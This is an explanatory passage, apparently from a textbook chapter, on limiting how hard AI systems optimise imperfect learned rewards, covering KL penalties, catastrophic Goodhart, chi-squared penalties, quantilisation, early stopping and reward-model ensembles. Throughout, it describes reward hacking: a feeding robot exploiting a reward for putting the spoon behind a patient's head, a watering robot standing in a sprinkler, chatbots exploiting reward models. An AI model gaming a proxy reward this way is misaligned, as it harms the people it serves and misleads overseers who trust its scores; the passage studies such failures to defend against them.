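Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. It also responded well to correction. After it built a wall too high, a player removed one block and the assistant removed the rest of the excess.

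These results show that an assistant can be useful while staying uncertain among an enormous number of goals, but not that it is safer than one that optimises a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback because it did not fit the game well, and neither of the other assistants in the table optimised a reward. The assistant was also given the exact form of the reward, and every goal was a house from the same collection as its training examples. If a player had wanted the assistant to leave a particular corner alone or build more slowly, no setting of θ could have represented that preference.

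Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and a second language model, given the task description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear, and it would still get a low score if it fooled the simulated person. But the judge's score would be a proxy reward, and training would push the assistant towards whatever the judge overrates.

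## Limiting how far the inferred reward is optimised

A designer who cannot correct the inferred reward can still limit how hard a robot optimises it. Most methods start from a policy that the designer trusts, such as one that imitates people, and penalise or forbid large departures from it. This keeps the robot near situations where the reward is likely to be accurate. But the limit also reduces the robot's performance when the reward is right, and the designer does not know whether it is.

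### The KL penalty

Developers of chatbots usually add a KL penalty. Instead of the inferred reward R̂ alone, training maximises

E[R̂] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the trusted policy, π is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in the drawer experiments, the best policy gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its probability under the trusted policy times exp(R̂/β).

Suppose the trusted policy feeds the patient properly 999 times in 1,000 and moves the spoon behind the patient's head once. The learned reward gives 3 for feeding and 10 for the spoon behind the head. After training, the odds of the spoon going behind the head are

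(1/999) · exp(7/β).

This happens 3 per cent of the time with β = 2, 52 per cent with β = 1, and almost always with β = 0.5.

Now suppose that the rare behaviour is a gentler way of feeding and really is worth 10. With β = 2, the robot still uses it only 3 per cent of the time, so the patient gets 3.2 on average instead of nearly 10.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a strong enough penalty makes a wrong reward safe to optimise depends on how often very large errors occur. They write the inferred reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential such as e^(−x) or e^(−x/100).

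Suppose that under the trusted policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which makes its distribution heavy-tailed. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it produces errors above t with probability 10/t. If t is 1,000, it produces them 1 per cent of the time. These errors average 1,500, so the expected inferred reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only 0.15. If t is a million, the new policy produces errors above t once in 100,000 attempts. The expected inferred reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. However strong the KL penalty is, the gain in inferred reward therefore outweighs it when t is large enough. If errors above t instead had probability e^(−t) under the trusted policy, the same change of policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

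Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem implies less harm than the name suggests. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the trusted one earns almost the same true reward, so the training neither helps the patient nor does much harm. They also note that such policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them.

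For light-tailed errors, they proved a reassuring result that requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Weakening the penalty then raises the average true reward without limit, as long as the true reward itself has no upper limit. Independence matters because

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

If the true reward V and the error X are unrelated, favouring behaviour with large errors has no effect on V. V therefore rises as much as it would if the robot optimised V alone with the same β.

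Real errors are unlikely to be independent of the true reward. For example, a chatbot that writes very long answers to raise its reward-model score may also become less useful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, yet optimisation achieves little. The true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and only ordinary answers, with a true reward between −1 and 1, have any error. The highest proxy scores then go to ordinary answers with large positive errors. The paper gives the average true reward of the top answers as 0 in the limit. It is actually 1, because better answers need a smaller error to reach the top, but the limit is finite either way.

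They tested two published reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. The larger model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that neither model has the problem, though the search covered a tiny share of the possible strings and measured the reward, not the error directly.

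Light tails do not rule out over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues found in similar systems. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward are related. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason training on imperfect rewards has worked. A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can make the reward wrong in another way. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

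### A penalty that made robots worse

Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty to their misidentified rewards to keep the robot close to the states and actions in the reward's training data, but the resulting policies did even worse. That divergence can't be calculated exactly for a robot arm, so they estimated it with the kind of classifier they had used to measure distribution shift. They trained the classifier beforehand and kept it fixed.

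None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. Their explanation is that the robot could exploit the classifier too. A new kind of behaviour could get a falsely low divergence estimate from it, just as the spoon behind the head had got a falsely high reward from the reward network. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using a fixed estimate of the penalty than against the penalty itself. Chatbot developers avoid this problem because they can read off the probability that each policy gives to every word.

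### Constraining where the robot goes

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan also use a classifier to estimate a divergence, but they keep retraining the classifier as the policy changes. Their method follows from a definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

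This definition is less demanding than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every inferred reward is hackable. It also fits learned rewards. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the trusted policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance on that behaviour, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. The feeding reward could easily meet this condition and still be wrong in the region behind the patient's head.

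The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

where χ² measures how far the robot has moved from the trusted policy:

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a).

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time the new policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and μ₀(s, a) is the same share for the trusted policy.

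Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. If the proxy return rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true return must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the proxy return rises by 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee any increase in the true return. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², which is 1 here, so the largest increase the formula can guarantee is 0.5. If r were 0.3, that maximum would be about 0.15.

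The χ² measure penalises rare states much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the trusted policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time in some state and the new policy spends all its time there, the KL divergence is 9.2, while χ² is 9,999.

Constraining the time spent in each state also limits small changes in action that add up. Suppose the trusted policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of moving the spoon behind the head, where it then stays, and the new policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.0014 per step, but over 1,000 steps the chance that the spoon ends up behind the head rises from 10 to 63 per cent. The paper proves that for almost any penalty on differences in action, however the designer scales it, there is some environment where it can favour a policy worse than the trusted one. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the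 whole answer counts as one action, so constraining actions is equivalent to constraining states.

The experiments used the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks and added two more. In one, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler where every tomato looks watered. The other is a chatbot task with a gold reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' work. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

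| | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

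Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was worse than using the trusted policy in every task. The usual KL penalty prevented this in most tasks but brought no real improvement in the epidemic or insulin tasks. The χ² penalty improved on the trusted policy in every task. For the chatbot, the median difference between the penalties was small, but in one of the five runs with the KL penalty, a judging model rated the chatbot's answers above the trusted policy's only 12 per cent of the time. No run with the χ² penalty fell below 52 per cent.

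These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. In the traffic task, reducing the strength of the KL penalty on actions from 0.00025 to 0.0001 lowered the true reward from −1.33 to −45.7. The theory recommends a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), but to calculate r, a designer needs the true reward for at least a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour.

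A robot limited in this way may also give up much of the possible improvement. In the epidemic task, the χ² penalty achieved about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. Part of that gap comes from the proxy, which left out political cost. The penalty may also have contributed, because it kept the robot close to a trusted policy that imitated strategies governments had used or researchers had written, and the best strategy may have looked quite different. The guarantee does not apply to a policy that does something the trusted policy never does. *Correlated Proxies* also constructs cases where some policy beats the trusted one on both the proxy and the true reward, but the formula cannot certify any improvement.

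### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation limits how much more likely the robot can make any action than it is under a trusted policy. The robot ranks the trusted policy's actions by inferred reward, keeps the top fraction q and chooses among them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed this method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

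No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. So for any kind of harm that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the trusted policy.

This holds however wrong the inferred reward is. In the earlier list of 1,000 options, one option is a disaster worth −100 but has the highest rating. If the trusted policy chooses at random, its expected harm from the disaster is 0.1.

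| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the disaster | Limit on expected harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | −9.1 |

The limit is exact here because the disaster is always among the options kept. With q at 50 per cent, the robot does better than the trusted policy even though the reward is badly wrong. To choose q sensibly, the designer needs some idea of how much harm the trusted policy does, but does not need to know which option is the disaster.

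Quantilisation also stops a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed errors as it can under a KL penalty. In the earlier example with a threshold of a million, the new policy made huge errors ten trillion times as likely, whereas a quantiliser with q = 10 per cent can make them at most 10 times as likely. A very small q brings back part of the problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, choosing only among ever higher scores returns the average true reward to its original level.

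*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) bounds the regret of a similar agent, which chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one state in 10,000 has a corrupt observed reward, and that at least 1 per cent of states have an observed reward of 0.99 or more. At most one in 100 of those high-reward states is corrupt, and the rest have a true reward of at least 0.99. The agent therefore averages a true reward of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, whereas an agent that always chose the state with the highest observed reward could get almost nothing if that state were corrupt.

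The guarantee weakens if the robot quantilises each step separately. With q = 50 per cent, ten steps can make a harmful sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this but requires the robot to compare them. As with the KL penalty, the limit is just as strict when the inferred reward is correct. If one plan in 1,000 is far better than the rest, a robot with q = 10 per cent will choose it only once in 100 attempts on average.

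### Stopping early

A designer can also run ordinary training and stop it before the true reward falls. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the inferred reward keeps rising throughout training. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected their gold score in much the same way as stopping early.

Aouad and colleagues cite Karwowski and colleagues (2024), who explain the turning point geometrically. Their explanation uses the same picture as the hackability theorem, in which the possible policies fill a region and each reward points in one direction. Early in training, the policy can move straight along the proxy's direction, which usually raises the true reward too. Once the policy reaches the edge of the region, it has to move along the edge, which may lower the true reward.

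This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer is confident that the true reward's direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's. Any policy change within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction then raises the true reward or leaves it unchanged, so training can continue safely until a change falls outside that range. If the designer allows for an error of 60 degrees, the safe range shrinks to 30 degrees and training usually has to stop sooner, even if the proxy is perfect.

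Aouad and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the amount of data. In their theory, the allowed KL divergence should grow roughly as ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers in the dataset that would suit a given question. If p is 1 per cent, the limit is about 1.8 for 600 comparisons, which corresponds to picking the best of 16 answers, and 8 for 300,000 comparisons. However, the designer has to guess p, and the theory determines how the limit should grow more precisely than it determines the exact value.

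Monitoring the true reward directly is safer if people can judge samples of the policy's behaviour during training. They need to judge samples often, because the traffic experiments showed that the true reward can drop suddenly. Stopping training as soon as the judgements get worse also risks stopping at a temporary dip.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. The designer can train the policy to maximise the lowest of their scores, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods discourage answers that only one model overrates.

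Suppose each of five models has a 10 per cent chance of overrating a certain bad answer. The lowest of their scores is too high only if all five overrate it. The chance of that is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they all make the same errors.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported that cautious use of an ensemble almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in the range tested. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, finding that the policy could still exploit errors that all members of an ensemble shared. Ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in their final training, and both did better than single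 models.

That is to be expected when all the members learn from data with the same spurious feature. If every recording shows the spoon approaching from the front, adding members does not help, but adding a few recordings of the spoon behind the head would. An ensemble can also give up gains, because its members may disagree about an unfamiliar answer that is excellent.

### Relearning the reward during training

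If a reward fails because the policy has moved away from the training data, the designer can collect judgements of the new behaviour and update the reward, without requiring the policy to stay where it started. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, but the preliminary test by Tien and colleagues failed even after 50 rounds of updates.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the idea to handwritten rewards. The method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it, using comparisons that include the latest policy's behaviour. This needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, probably because the written reward was already mostly right.

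For large language models, retraining the whole reward model after every update takes a lot of computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that needs less. The reward model receives the chatbot's internal activations as well as the text of its answer, and training updates only the small part of the reward model that combines the two and produces a score. The activations have no influence on the score at first, but their influence grows as training proceeds.

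Compared with ordinary training, R2M raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares chatbots' answers, and by 6.3 per cent on a summarisation task. These are useful gains for little extra computation, but the model judging AlpacaEval 2 may share some of the reward model's preferences.

The larger concern is that R2M collects no new human judgements. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the answer that the reward model itself scored highest over the one it scored lowest. This can help the reward model keep track of a changing chatbot, but it provides no independent evidence that the higher-scoring answer is better. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots when they adapt to each other. If the feeding robot's reward were updated this way, the spoon behind the patient's head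 would count as the preferred example, and each update would strengthen the mistake.
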